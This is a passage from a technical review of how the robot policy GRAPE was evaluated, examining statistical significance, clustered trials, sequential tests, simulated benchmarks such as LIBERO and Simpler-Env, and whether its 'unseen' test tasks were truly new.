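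|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 22.5 | 0.071 | 0.49 |
| New background | 19 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 18.0 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| New background and extra objects | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 23.3 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| New objects | 10 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 27.5 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| New actions | 17 of 70 | 25 of 70 | 11.4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| New wording | 18 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 5.0 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Left and right | 6 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 26.7 | 0.054 | 0.38 |

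Only the gain on new objects is significant before the correction, and none of the gains is significant after it. These trials don't give a firm answer on whether GRAPE handles new backgrounds better, or whether it understands left and right better.

The gains may still be real. Suppose alignment raised success from 32% to 50% in every group. A group with 40 trials per policy would then reach significance only a little more than a third of the time, so a real but moderate improvement should produce some near misses. The Bonferroni correction is also strict, because it limits the chance of even one false positive among the seven tests.

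The differences between groups deserve even less weight. The gains range from 5 points for new wording to 27.5 points for new objects, but if the true gain were identical in all seven groups, this many trials would still produce a spread at least this wide about 70% of the time. The spread therefore gives little reason to think that preference alignment helps more with objects than with language.

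### When trials are not independent

The calculations so far assume that every trial adds fresh information, an assumption that can fail badly. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy after a laboratory reorganization, and its successes fell from 13 of 20 trials to none of eight. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.002 for this difference, even though the policy was the same. The test correctly rules out luck, but it can't distinguish a better policy from a change in the setup, such as a moved camera.

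Trials that share a task, an object or a session tend to have similar outcomes, which is called *clustering*. With *m* trials in each cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the uncertainty in a success rate grows as if the number of trials had shrunk by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

GRAPE has ten trials per task. If the correlation within a task were 0.2, to take an illustrative value, the variance of the overall success rate would be 2.8 times what it would be with independent trials, and 300 trials would carry about as much information as 107 independent ones. The z-test's p-value would rise from 0.00001 to 0.007 for the overall gain over the base policy, and from 0.007 to 0.11 for the gain over OpenVLA-DPO. The spread of the published task totals suggests lower correlations, about 0.09 for GRAPE and 0.04 for OpenVLA-DPO. With those values, the p-value for the gain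 over OpenVLA-DPO would be about 0.03.

This correction can be too strong when both policies attempt the same tasks. If milk is easy to grasp and towels are hard to fold for both, comparing the policies task by task removes those shared differences in difficulty. Each task then counts as one observation, no matter how similar its ten trials are.

A *sign test* ignores tied tasks and treats the others as coin tosses. In version 1 of the paper, GRAPE beat the base policy on 22 tasks and lost to it on three. If neither policy were better, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.0002. In version 2, GRAPE leads in all seven task groups, and counting each group only once gives a probability of 0.016. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the seven gains, puts the average gain at 19 points, with a confidence interval of about 12 to 27 (p = 0.001). The overall improvement is therefore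 still statistically significant when the 300 trials per policy are reduced to seven observations.

GRAPE leads on all four in-domain tasks, but if each task were equally likely to favor either policy, one policy would lead on all four with probability 0.125. Four tasks are therefore too few for a sign test to show a significant difference.

GRAPE's lead over OpenVLA-DPO is oddly even across tasks. GRAPE did better on 23 of the 30 tasks, equally well on six and worse on one, and on 21 tasks it led by exactly one or two successes out of ten. Independent trials at these success rates would have left it behind on six or seven tasks by chance. The evenness also explains the sign test's p-value of 0.000003, which is thousands of times smaller than the 0.009 from Fisher's test. A sign test counts tasks instead of trials, which discards information, so it should normally give the weaker result.

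Matched starting positions could produce such regularity, because an arrangement that is easy for one policy is often easy for the other. But the base policy started from the same positions, and it beat GRAPE on about as many tasks as expected by chance. The published counts aren't enough to identify the cause. Until someone explains the pattern, 0.009 is the safer figure to quote, though even that figure depends on nothing in the room having changed before the team ran OpenVLA-DPO's trials.

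Tasks can also form clusters, as when several use the same object. Abuelsamen recommends treating the object, not the trial, as the unit of analysis when a policy is supposed to work on objects in general. GRAPE's in-domain tasks and its two groups with new backgrounds include 12 tasks but only five objects.

| Object | Tasks | Base policy | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 2 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
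| Banana | 2 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Milk | 3 | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Salt bottle | 3 | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Grape | 2 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The corn and the salt bottle account for 19 of the 25 extra successes, and there was no gain on the banana. Fisher's test on the 120 trials per policy gives a p-value of 0.002, while a t-test on the five objects gives 0.06. There is good evidence that GRAPE handles these objects better, but the evidence that it would do so with other objects in the same test is weaker and comes largely from tasks outside these three groups.

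In some newer evaluations, outcomes are not independent of one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, has a robot work through a series of jobs without resetting the scene, so a part misplaced in one job can spoil the next. It therefore recommends treating a whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the usual corrections for clustering are unreliable when there are few runs. *Memory Without Curation* pools outcomes from different tasks but acknowledges that they are only exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't matter, and not strictly independent draws from one distribution.

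### Is it fair to ask for more trials?

Robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the objects by hand after each attempt and large policies take a long time to run. To follow RoboLab's advice of 100 trials per task, GRAPE would have needed 3,000 trials for each policy. Counting only tests of this size would exclude most academic laboratories and favor papers that test one task exhaustively over papers that test many.

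Testing many tasks is also a better use of the time if the question is whether alignment helps in general. Three hundred trials on one task would measure the gain on that task precisely but provide no information about others. Ten trials on each of 30 tasks can't establish whether alignment helps on any single task, but they can show a consistent direction across tasks, which is evidence of a general effect. GRAPE's lead over its base policy in all seven groups would be surprising if alignment had done nothing, even though no group's gain is statistically significant by itself after correction for multiple tests.

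The argument supports only a claim about the average over these tasks. It doesn't support the separate in-domain headline result, which rests on four of them. It also can't separate the effect of training from that of anything else that affected all the tasks at once, such as a change in lighting between sessions. And all 30 tasks tested the same checkpoint of each policy, so they can't show how much the result would vary if the team trained GRAPE again. More trials wouldn't fix these last two problems, so a laboratory that can run only 300 trials per policy would do better to interleave the policies and include a second training run than to repeat each task more often.

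### Reaching a verdict with fewer trials

Many teams decide how long to test as the results come in. They run ten trials, see a promising gap that isn't quite significant, and add ten more. With an ordinary significance test, this is a form of *p-hacking*, because each look at the data is another chance to get a significant result by luck. A team that tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two equally good policies about 14% of the time. GRAPE's in-domain p-value of 0.071 is close enough to 0.05 to tempt a team to run more trials.

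*Sequential tests* account for repeated checks of the results. Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP for comparing two robot policies on success or failure. The evaluator sets the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the two running totals of successes determine whether to declare the new policy better, declare it worse, or continue. Snyder and colleagues computed the decision boundaries so that the chance of a false positive over the whole sequence stays below the chosen limit. If the trials run out before a decision, the test is inconclusive. In their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods, with the largest savings when the policies had similar success rates.

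Pass-or-fail scoring wastes information in another way. A robot that carries out nearly the whole task and one that never moves both score zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence *X* that starts at 1 and changes after every pair of trials:

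$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)$$

$r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and the old policy in pair *n*. The number $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, is like the share of a gambler's money staked on the new policy, and the method must set it before the pair's result is known. With $\xi_n$ = 0.5, *X* is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds, halved if only the old one does, and unchanged if they tie. The evaluator may declare the new policy better as soon as *X* reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5 to the eighth power is about 25.6.

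If the new policy is no better, the bets are at best fair, and a gambler who makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. An evaluator who declares an improvement only when the stake has grown 20-fold can therefore check after every trial and still keep the false-positive rate to at most 5%.

The paper replays trials from the Toyota Research Institute's comparison of multitask and single-task policies, which covered five tasks on the robot and five in simulation. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies. When a comparison was inconclusive, the total includes all of its trials.

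| Platform | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulator | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

Graded scores reduced the number of robot trials by about 43%, and the number of simulated ones by 70%. For cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, 50 trials per policy weren't enough to reach a verdict with pass-or-fail scores, but 29 and 36 were enough with graded scores. A fifth robot task, fitting a bicycle rotor, stayed undecided with either kind of score. The size of the reductions depends partly on the starting point, Toyota's 50 trials per task, which Snyder and colleagues describe as an arbitrary choice.

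Both methods assume independent trials from an unchanging setup, so neither solves the problem of clustering. *HolidayFactory 1.0* makes this point about sequential tests in its own setting. An early verdict can make the problem worse if all the trials behind it came from one afternoon.

Graded scoring also changes what is measured, from whether the robot finished the task to how far it got. The published GRAPE counts can be used to calculate a rough graded score, with half a point for grasping the object and half for completing the task. On the four tasks with reworded instructions, GRAPE completed slightly more attempts than the base policy but grasped the object less often, so it scores 52.5% against the base policy's 55% and no longer leads in all seven groups. A laboratory that chose its scoring after seeing these results could report either outcome, so it has to write down the scale,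 like the stopping rule, before the first trial.

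## What simulated benchmark scores measure

The main obstacle to running more robot trials is putting the objects back by hand, which a simulator makes unnecessary. In GRAPE's real-robot tests, each policy attempted a task ten times, while 50 attempts are common in simulation, so luck in individual trials affects simulated scores less. But even a score from 2,000 simulated trials describes one trained network on a fixed list of tasks in an artificial scene, and those limits can matter more than luck.

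### LIBERO and Simpler-Env

LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Most papers on VLA models use four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies the layout of the same objects, the Object suite varies the objects, and the Goal suite varies what the robot has to do with them. The Long suite contains tasks with several steps, such as turning on a stove and putting a frying pan on it. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual procedure of 50 trials per task, which gives 500 trials per suite and 2,000 in total. A program compares the final state of the scene with the goal, so no human has to judge close cases.

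LIBERO measures how reliably a policy carries out tasks it was trained on, although the names of its suites suggest tests of generalization. Policies normally train on demonstrations of the same 40 tasks used for testing. Shen and colleagues use 1,693 demonstrations, with 29 to 50 for each task. The camera and lighting stay the same at test time, and the objects' starting positions are the main variation within a task.

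Simpler-Env, by contrast, simulates real robot set-ups so that laboratories can test policies made for real robots without using the robots. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), Simpler-Env's designers tuned the simulated physics to match the real arms and edited the images to resemble the real camera views.

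Zhang and colleagues use Simpler-Env for both training and testing. Their base policy was trained to imitate 100 attempts that another policy, Octo, made in the simulator, and the ranked attempts used for preference alignment also come from there. GRAPE's Simpler-Env results therefore show what alignment does for a policy trained and tested in the same simulator.

### Sampling error with 500 and 2,000 trials

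For a policy with true success rate *p*, the 95% margin of error after *n* independent trials is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two policies have similar rates and each gets *n* trials, the margin for the difference between their rates is about 1.41 times the margin for either rate alone. The table gives both margins in percentage points.

| True success rate | One policy, 500 trials | Difference, 500 trials each | One policy, 2,000 trials | Difference, 2,000 trials each |
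|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 76.5% | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 97% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

These margins apply to the 40 LIBERO tasks themselves, not to household tasks in general.

### GRAPE's gains in the two simulators

On LIBERO, version 1 of GRAPE reports an average gain of 2.7 points over the base policy. For that base policy, Zhang and colleagues used the models released by OpenVLA's developers, one for each suite. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenVLA at 76.5%, so a gain of 2.7 points would put GRAPE at 79.2%. If each policy had the usual 2,000 trials, the gain barely exceeds sampling error, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.3 points (p = 0.04).

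Fei and colleagues list GRAPE at 80.2%, a point higher than version 1 implies. That would make the gain 3.7 points and the p-value about 0.005. Both calculations assume the usual number of trials, which Zhang and colleagues don't state. GRAPE's listed score on the Spatial suite, 88.5%, can't come from a single set of 500 trials, because the score would then be a multiple of 0.2%. It may be an average over several sets.

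The gains in the four suites are also surprisingly even, between 3.5 and 3.9 points. With 500 trials per suite, sampling error would typically spread the measured gains over about five points even if the true gains were equal. Starting both policies from identical positions would narrow the spread, though probably not to 0.4 points.

The evidence from Simpler-Env is stronger. Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of trials there either, but every task score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task. The counts below are based on that estimate.

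| Tasks | Trials per policy | Base policy | GRAPE | Gain in points (95% interval) | z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 200 | 55 | 85 | 15.0 (6 to 24) | 0.002 |
| New objects | 150 | 49 | 61 | 8.0 (−3 to 19) | 0.15 |
| New sizes and shapes | 400 | 118 | 167 | 12.3 (6 to 19) | 0.0003 |
| New wording | 200 | 56 | 94 | 19.0 (10 to 28) | 0.0001 |
| All 19 tasks | 950 | 278 | 407 | 13.6 (9 to 18) | below 0.0001 |

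The in-domain gain, reported as a rise from 28% to 43%, clearly exceeds sampling error, as do two of the three gains on altered tasks. The third, on new objects, is small enough to be due to chance.

However, the 19 tasks involve few objects. Six are versions of putting a carrot on a plate, and six are versions of putting a spoon on a towel. Successes rose from 88 to 146 out of 300 on the carrot tasks and from 87 to 104 on the spoon tasks, though the spoon increase could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The average gain of 13.6 points therefore depends heavily on how many tasks involve a carrot.

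Some of the smaller differences in GRAPE are also within sampling error. Zhang and colleagues ran two more rounds of alignment after the one they report, and the average success rate rose from 43.1% to 44.8% and then 44.9%. With 950 trials per policy, the margin of error for a difference between two policies is about 4.4 percentage points, so the later rounds may have added nothing.

The same margin applies to the experiment that removed one ranking signal at a time. Removing the success indicator clearly lowered scores, but the three reduced versions scored within 4.2 points of each other, too close to establish which signal contributes most. The margin is also uncertain because some published averages don't fit 50 trials per task. For example, one version's 34.33% on new objects would mean 51.5 successes out of 150.

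### Little room above 95%

GRAPE's 80% on LIBERO is now far below the best scores. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, a policy trained only to copy actions reached 96.5%, and the best of their other policies reached 98.15%, with 37 failures in 2,000 trials. Fei and colleagues reached 99.2% with SRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards failed attempts according to how closely they resemble successful ones. *PAPO-VLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% for another reinforcement-learning method.

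For a base policy with a 96.5% success rate, a gain of 2.7 points would mean eliminating more than three quarters of its failures. Smaller gains are harder to detect. A test with 80% power to distinguish success rates of 97% and 98% needs about 3,800 trials per policy, nearly twice the usual number.

A one-point gain at this level can still be valuable, since going from 97% to 98% removes a third of the failures. But other differences between papers easily produce a gap of the same size. Guo and colleagues list OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, at 91%, while Fei and colleagues list it at 95.3%. Fei and colleagues also report 91.0% for an OpenVLA variant with only one camera, so the choice of cameras may explain the difference. Whatever its cause, the difference is larger than GRAPE's gain on this benchmark.

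### Variation between checkpoints and training runs

A checkpoint is a state of a network saved during training. Developers usually save several and test one or more. Shen and colleagues tested checkpoints saved after 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 updates. For one of their policies, half the training examples were for actions and half were for predicting a compressed code for how the camera image changes. On LIBERO's Long suite, its checkpoints scored 73.2%, 84.0%, 91.4% and 89.8%, in that order.

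The last change is within sampling error, but the rise from 84.0% to 91.4% is not (p = 0.0004). The method was the same in both tests. A laboratory that compared a baseline saved at 40,000 updates with a "new method" saved at 50,000 could report a gain of more than seven points from additional training alone.

Preference alignment is itself additional training, so some of GRAPE's gain may come from the extra training alone. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the action-copying policy's average over all four suites rose 3.3 points between 30,000 and 60,000 updates, from 93.2% to 96.5%, which is about as much as GRAPE gained. Their policies were still learning the tasks at 40,000 updates, though, and GRAPE's short fine-tuning of a finished model would probably have a smaller effect.

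The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a comparison. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained one policy partly to predict features of future camera images, using a vision model called V-JEPA 2. The control policy had the same network and training settings but learned only actions. The table gives both policies' average LIBERO scores.

| Updates | Control | With future-image prediction | Difference in points |
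|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 96.40% | 96.55% | +0.15 |
| 40,000 | 97.55% | 97.10% | −0.45 |
| 50,000 | 97.20% | 96.50% | −0.70 |
| 60,000 | 96.85% | 97.95% | +1.10 |

The final difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03). Readers would conclude from that row alone that predicting future images helps on LIBERO, but might conclude from the previous row that it hurts. Publishing all four rows shows that the effect is too small or unstable to support either conclusion.

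Training runs also differ because of randomness. A *training seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, which affects choices such as the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks. An *evaluation seed* changes only the random choices during testing, so repeating a test with new evaluation seeds measures the same network again.

Shen and colleagues tested their action-copying policy on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot follows five instructions in a row. Over three evaluation seeds, the policy completed the whole sequence 71.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Sampling error from 1,000 sequences alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The variation between seeds therefore mostly reflects chance in individual trials, and it doesn't show how a second training run would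 turn out.

If a laboratory trains *k* networks with the same method and tests each in *n* trials, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between training runs. More trials reduce only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is one percentage point and each of two methods gets a single training run. The margin for the difference between the methods would then be 2.8 points even with an unlimited number of trials, slightly more than the LIBERO gain in version 1 of GRAPE. Only more training runs can reduce it.

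### What happens when the scene changes

LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark whose lead author also led the work on SRPO, changes seven features of LIBERO's tasks: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. The table gives some of the success rates that Fei and colleagues report, including those for two of the seven changes.

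| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Camera changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 58.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 69.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 79.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 68.4% | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| SRPO | 99.2% | 59.6% | 17.1% | 81.8% |

OpenVLA, the model that GRAPE fine-tunes, almost never succeeded once the camera had changed. The other five policies score within five points of each other on LIBERO, but their LIBERO-Plus scores range from 42.9% to 69.6%. RIPT-VLA, another reinforcement-learning method, scores 2.2 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO but 1.2 points lower on LIBERO-Plus. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a policy will succeed in a slightly different scene.

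Part of the difference comes from the robots' sensors. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the wrist and readings of the arm's position, while UniVLA and SRPO use only one outside camera. Training on LIBERO-Plus data also raised OpenVLA-OFT's score to 79.5% overall and 92.8% with a changed camera, so developers can train policies for this benchmark as they did for the original.

A gain from training can be real even if the policy scores low on LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned SRPO's underlying model by ordinary imitation on the full set of demonstrations. That policy scored 91.0% on LIBERO and 51.1% on LIBERO-Plus. SRPO scored 8.2 points higher on LIBERO and 8.5 points higher on LIBERO-Plus, so its advantage persisted under the changes in LIBERO-Plus even though both policies did much worse.

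These results are not enough to make the same check for GRAPE. Fei and colleagues include GRAPE in their LIBERO comparison but not in their LIBERO-Plus comparison, which has no other preference-aligned policy either. GRAPE's altered tasks in Simpler-Env vary object size, object shape and instruction wording, but not the camera.

RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, randomizes clutter, lighting, background, table height and instruction wording in its standard tests. Guo and colleagues ran 12 of its 50 tasks, with 100 trials each. Their method averages 64% on these tasks, compared with 96% on LIBERO, and OpenVLA-OFT averages 38%. These lower scores leave much more room for a training method to show a benefit, but GRAPE again appears only in the LIBERO results.

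### Whether simulated success predicts real success

Badithela and colleagues report that Simpler-Env's rankings of VLA models matched those its designers obtained from tests on real robots. They also cite similar results for other simulators and for video models that predict what the camera would show. These results support using a simulator to choose between policies. They are weaker evidence for the size of a gain, because a simulator can rank policies correctly while exaggerating the differences between them. A simulator may also fail to distinguish two versions of the same policy.

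GRAPE's results agree with this evidence. In Simpler-Env, Octo had an average success rate of 18.6%, the base policy 29.5%, OpenVLA-DPO 33.7% and GRAPE 43.1%. The order was the same on the real robot, at 5.7%, 32.3%, 39.3% and 50.3%. Two random orderings of four policies would match one time in 24.

The sizes of the gains match less closely. New wording produced GRAPE's largest gain in the simulator, 19 points, but its smallest on the robot, 5 points. For new objects, the gain was 8 points in the simulator and 27.5 on the robot. The small robot samples, the different tasks or the different arms could explain these reversals. Simpler-Env simulated a WidowX arm, while the real tests used a Franka.

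Shen and colleagues report that simulated gains carried over to real tasks for one type of training but not for another. A policy that learned partly by predicting a code for visual motion completed CALVIN's full five-instruction sequence 77.0% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the action-copying policy. On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, it did no better than the action-copying policy on any of them. Policies that learned to predict future images beat the action-copying policy on LIBERO and on all four real tasks.

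### Combining simulated and real trials

If a simulator is informative but biased, a few real trials can measure the bias and correct for it. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim, which estimates a policy's average score on a real robot in five steps:

1. Choose a large number of test situations at random, for example objects to pick up, and build a simulated copy of each.
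2. Run the policy in every simulated copy.
3. Select *n* of the situations at random and run the policy in those on the real robot as well.
4. For each of these *n* situations, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences.
5. Add that average to the mean simulated score over all the situations.

With *N* further situations that the policy attempts only in simulation, the estimate is

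$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the real score in situation *i* and $f_i$ is the simulated score. Suppose a policy averages 0.60 with 60 real objects and 0.70 with simulated copies of the same objects. The simulator is then too generous by 0.10. If the policy averages 0.66 over all 760 simulated objects, the estimate is 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56. This is lower than the 0.60 from the real trials alone, because the 60 objects were easier than average in the simulator.

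The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even when the simulator is consistently wrong. Whether the simulated trials also make it more precise depends on how well they predict which situations the policy handles well. With very many simulated trials, the variance of the estimate approaches

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\operatorname{Var}(f)-2\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}$$

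while real trials alone give Var(*Y*)/*n*. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, the simulator helps only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. Averaging several simulated runs for each situation makes *f* vary less, so a lower correlation can then be enough.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and added more than 2,000 simulated objects from an existing collection. The robot received partial credit, such as half a point for grasping an object without placing it. For each real starting position, the team averaged 20 simulated runs from nearby positions.

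The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested how well it handled other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones made the confidence interval 14% narrower than with real trials alone. SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25%. For a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%.

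The simulated trials gave no benefit when the team removed one difficult starting position from the π0 test. The policy then did well with most objects, and the simulator no longer predicted the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to −0.05. A laboratory therefore needs some matched trials to tell whether a large simulated test is worth running.

The method's guarantee also requires the real and simulated situations to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this because their additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. They removed simulated objects that had no real counterpart, but it is impossible to confirm by calculation that the rest were as difficult as the real ones.

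These experiments estimate the score of one policy at a time. To measure the benefit of preference alignment, a laboratory could let *Y* and *f* be the aligned policy's score minus the base policy's score on the same object. The simulator would then have to predict which objects alignment makes a difference on. Correctly identifying slippery objects as difficult for both policies would help little. Badithela and colleagues don't test whether a simulator can predict this difference, and GRAPE's published results can't settle the question because its simulated and real tests have no matching situations.

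## What counts as an unseen task

The larger of GRAPE's two headline figures for success, a relative gain of 58.20%, is for unseen tasks. A task can be new to a robot policy in one respect and familiar in another. For example, a policy may have had no demonstrations of putting a soft-drink can on a towel but have tried it five times while its developers were collecting preference data. Interpreting the figure therefore requires knowing when each policy could have encountered the test tasks and what was new about them.

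### Three chances to encounter a task

A policy may first encounter a supposedly unseen task in pretraining, when developers train a general model on recordings from many robots and laboratories. GRAPE fine-tunes OpenVLA, whose training data includes BridgeData V2, a large set of robot-arm recordings, according to Jetson AI Lab's guide to running the model. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) build a benchmark on the same dataset in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. Their standard example of a task, "put carrot on plate", is also one of GRAPE's simulated tasks.

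Few things on a kitchen table are certain to be new to a model trained on so much data, and it is hard to work out how far any given test departs from that data. Gao and colleagues therefore choose a task the robot is meant to perform and measure what happens when they change it, rather than trying to define novelty against everything the model has seen.

The second stage at which a policy may have seen a task is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). GRAPE's base policy for the real robot was fine-tuned on 220 demonstrations of picking and placing, 50 of pressing buttons and 50 of knocking things over. The aligned policy starts from this base policy, so the two share the same training data up to this point.

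The preference data are the third chance to see a task, and only the aligned policy learns from them. Suppose the demonstrations contain no cans. The developers have the base policy try to put a can on a towel, record five attempts, rank them and train the aligned policy on the ranking. Producing the attempts didn't change the base policy's network, so the task is still unseen for it. The aligned policy, however, has been trained on ranked attempts at the task. If it then beats the base policy in a test with the can, its lead may show only that this training helps. For the task to be unseen by both, the developers have to keep it out of the preference data as well.

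### The tasks behind GRAPE's preference data

Zhang and colleagues describe their preference data in an appendix but don't list the tasks. In Simpler-Env, they ran the base policy five times on each task and obtained 80 attempts, which implies 16 tasks. They call only four of their 19 test tasks in-domain. If those four were among the 16, the other 12 may or may not have come from the test.

One combination adds up to exactly 16 tasks: the four in-domain tasks, the eight with altered sizes and shapes, and the four with new wording. It leaves out only the three tasks with new objects. GRAPE's gain in simulation was smallest on those three, as one would expect if the aligned policy had practised all the others. But this is weak evidence, because the gain on new objects was about 7 points below the gain on the other 16 tasks, which is within sampling error (p = 0.27), and on the real robot the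 gain was largest on new objects.

The figure of 16 is uncertain. For LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues report five attempts for each sub-task but only 20 attempts in total, even though the four suites have 40 sub-tasks. If they count tasks as loosely for Simpler-Env, all 80 attempts could come from the four in-domain tasks.

On the real robot, the base policy attempted each of 15 tasks five times, and Zhang and colleagues kept 30 of the 75 attempts. Elsewhere in the appendix, they say they pair the highest-scoring attempt at each task with the lowest-scoring one, which would leave 30. The real-robot version of GRAPE therefore seems to have learned from just 15 pairs, one per task.

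Three of the 15 practice tasks were button tasks and two were knock-down tasks, the same numbers as in version 1's test of "action generalization." Zhang and colleagues mention that they had few objects for button pressing, which makes it more likely that practice and test used the same buttons. The other ten were pick-and-place tasks, a number that doesn't match any group in the test. The test has only four in-domain tasks, so at least six of the ten probably involved a different object or container. One of them may have been putting a grape in a black bowl, a task that appears in the test of new backgrounds. The appendix illustrates the ranking with cost functions for this task, but that doesn't prove that the team trained on it.

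Another problem with the action test is that the SFT demonstrations already include button presses and knock-downs, so both policies had already trained on these actions. Zhang and colleagues write that they added distracting backgrounds and objects to the button tests to create unseen scenarios, so those trials test new surroundings rather than new actions. Only towel folding, which version 2 added, is missing from the descriptions of both the demonstrations and the preference data. GRAPE's lead on that task, 5 successes to 2 in 20 trials each, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

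The released materials don't show whether the test tasks were new to the aligned policy. Zhang and colleagues' project website describes the test categories but not the tasks used for preference data. The download page for the simulated base policy, Hugging Face's *OpenVLA 7B SFT Simpler*, gives the model's size and a citation but no task list. The instructions attached to the 80 simulated and 75 real attempts would settle this. Without them, the 58.20% could be the success rate on new tasks, tasks the policy had practised, or a mixture.

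This doubt applies least to the robot tests with new surroundings. Zhang and colleagues mention distracting backgrounds only when describing the tests, so the backgrounds were probably new to both policies, whichever tasks the aligned policy had practised. Without the two grape tasks, successes in this group rose from 21 to 34 of 60 (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.03). Nine of the 13 extra successes came from the salt bottle.

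### What each kind of change tests

A task can be absent from all the training data and still be nearly identical to one that is present. GRAPE's unseen tasks range from a carrot 10% larger than usual to a towel that needs folding. STAR-Gen, the taxonomy that Gao and colleagues propose, sorts such changes by what they alter for the policy. A change is

- visual if the camera images at the start of the trial differ;
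- semantic if the instruction differs;
- behavioural if an expert would have to move differently to succeed.

A new tabletop is usually only a visual change. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini changes the picture, the instruction and the grip. The three labels can combine in seven ways, and the taxonomy divides these combinations into 22 narrower axes, such as camera position, object size and action verbs. The table shows how the labels apply to GRAPE's tests.

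| Test group | What differs from the in-domain tasks | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: new objects | Coke, Pepsi and Sprite cans | Visual, semantic and behavioural |
| Simulator: sizes and shapes | Carrot and spoon at 0.5 or 1.1 times normal size, or with a wider or longer collision box | Mainly visual and behavioural |
| Simulator: new wording | Rephrased instructions for the four in-domain tasks | Semantic |
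| Robot: new surroundings | Backgrounds and, in some tasks, extra objects; a grape in two of the eight tasks | Mainly visual |
| Robot: new objects | Chips, a juice box, a Fanta can and an item called "the K"; some new containers | Visual, semantic and behavioural |
| Robot: new actions | Buttons, items to knock over, towels | Visual, semantic and behavioural |
| Robot: new wording | New verbs, but also a pepper, an ice cream, a carrot and a grape | Visual, semantic and behavioural |
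| Robot: left and right | Objects, plates and buttons identified by position | Mainly semantic |

A collision box is the simplified shape a simulator uses to work out when objects touch. If the box is widened but the carrot looks the same, the policy has no sign of the difference until the gripper makes contact. None of the groups moves the camera, the change that almost always made OpenVLA fail in LIBERO-Plus.

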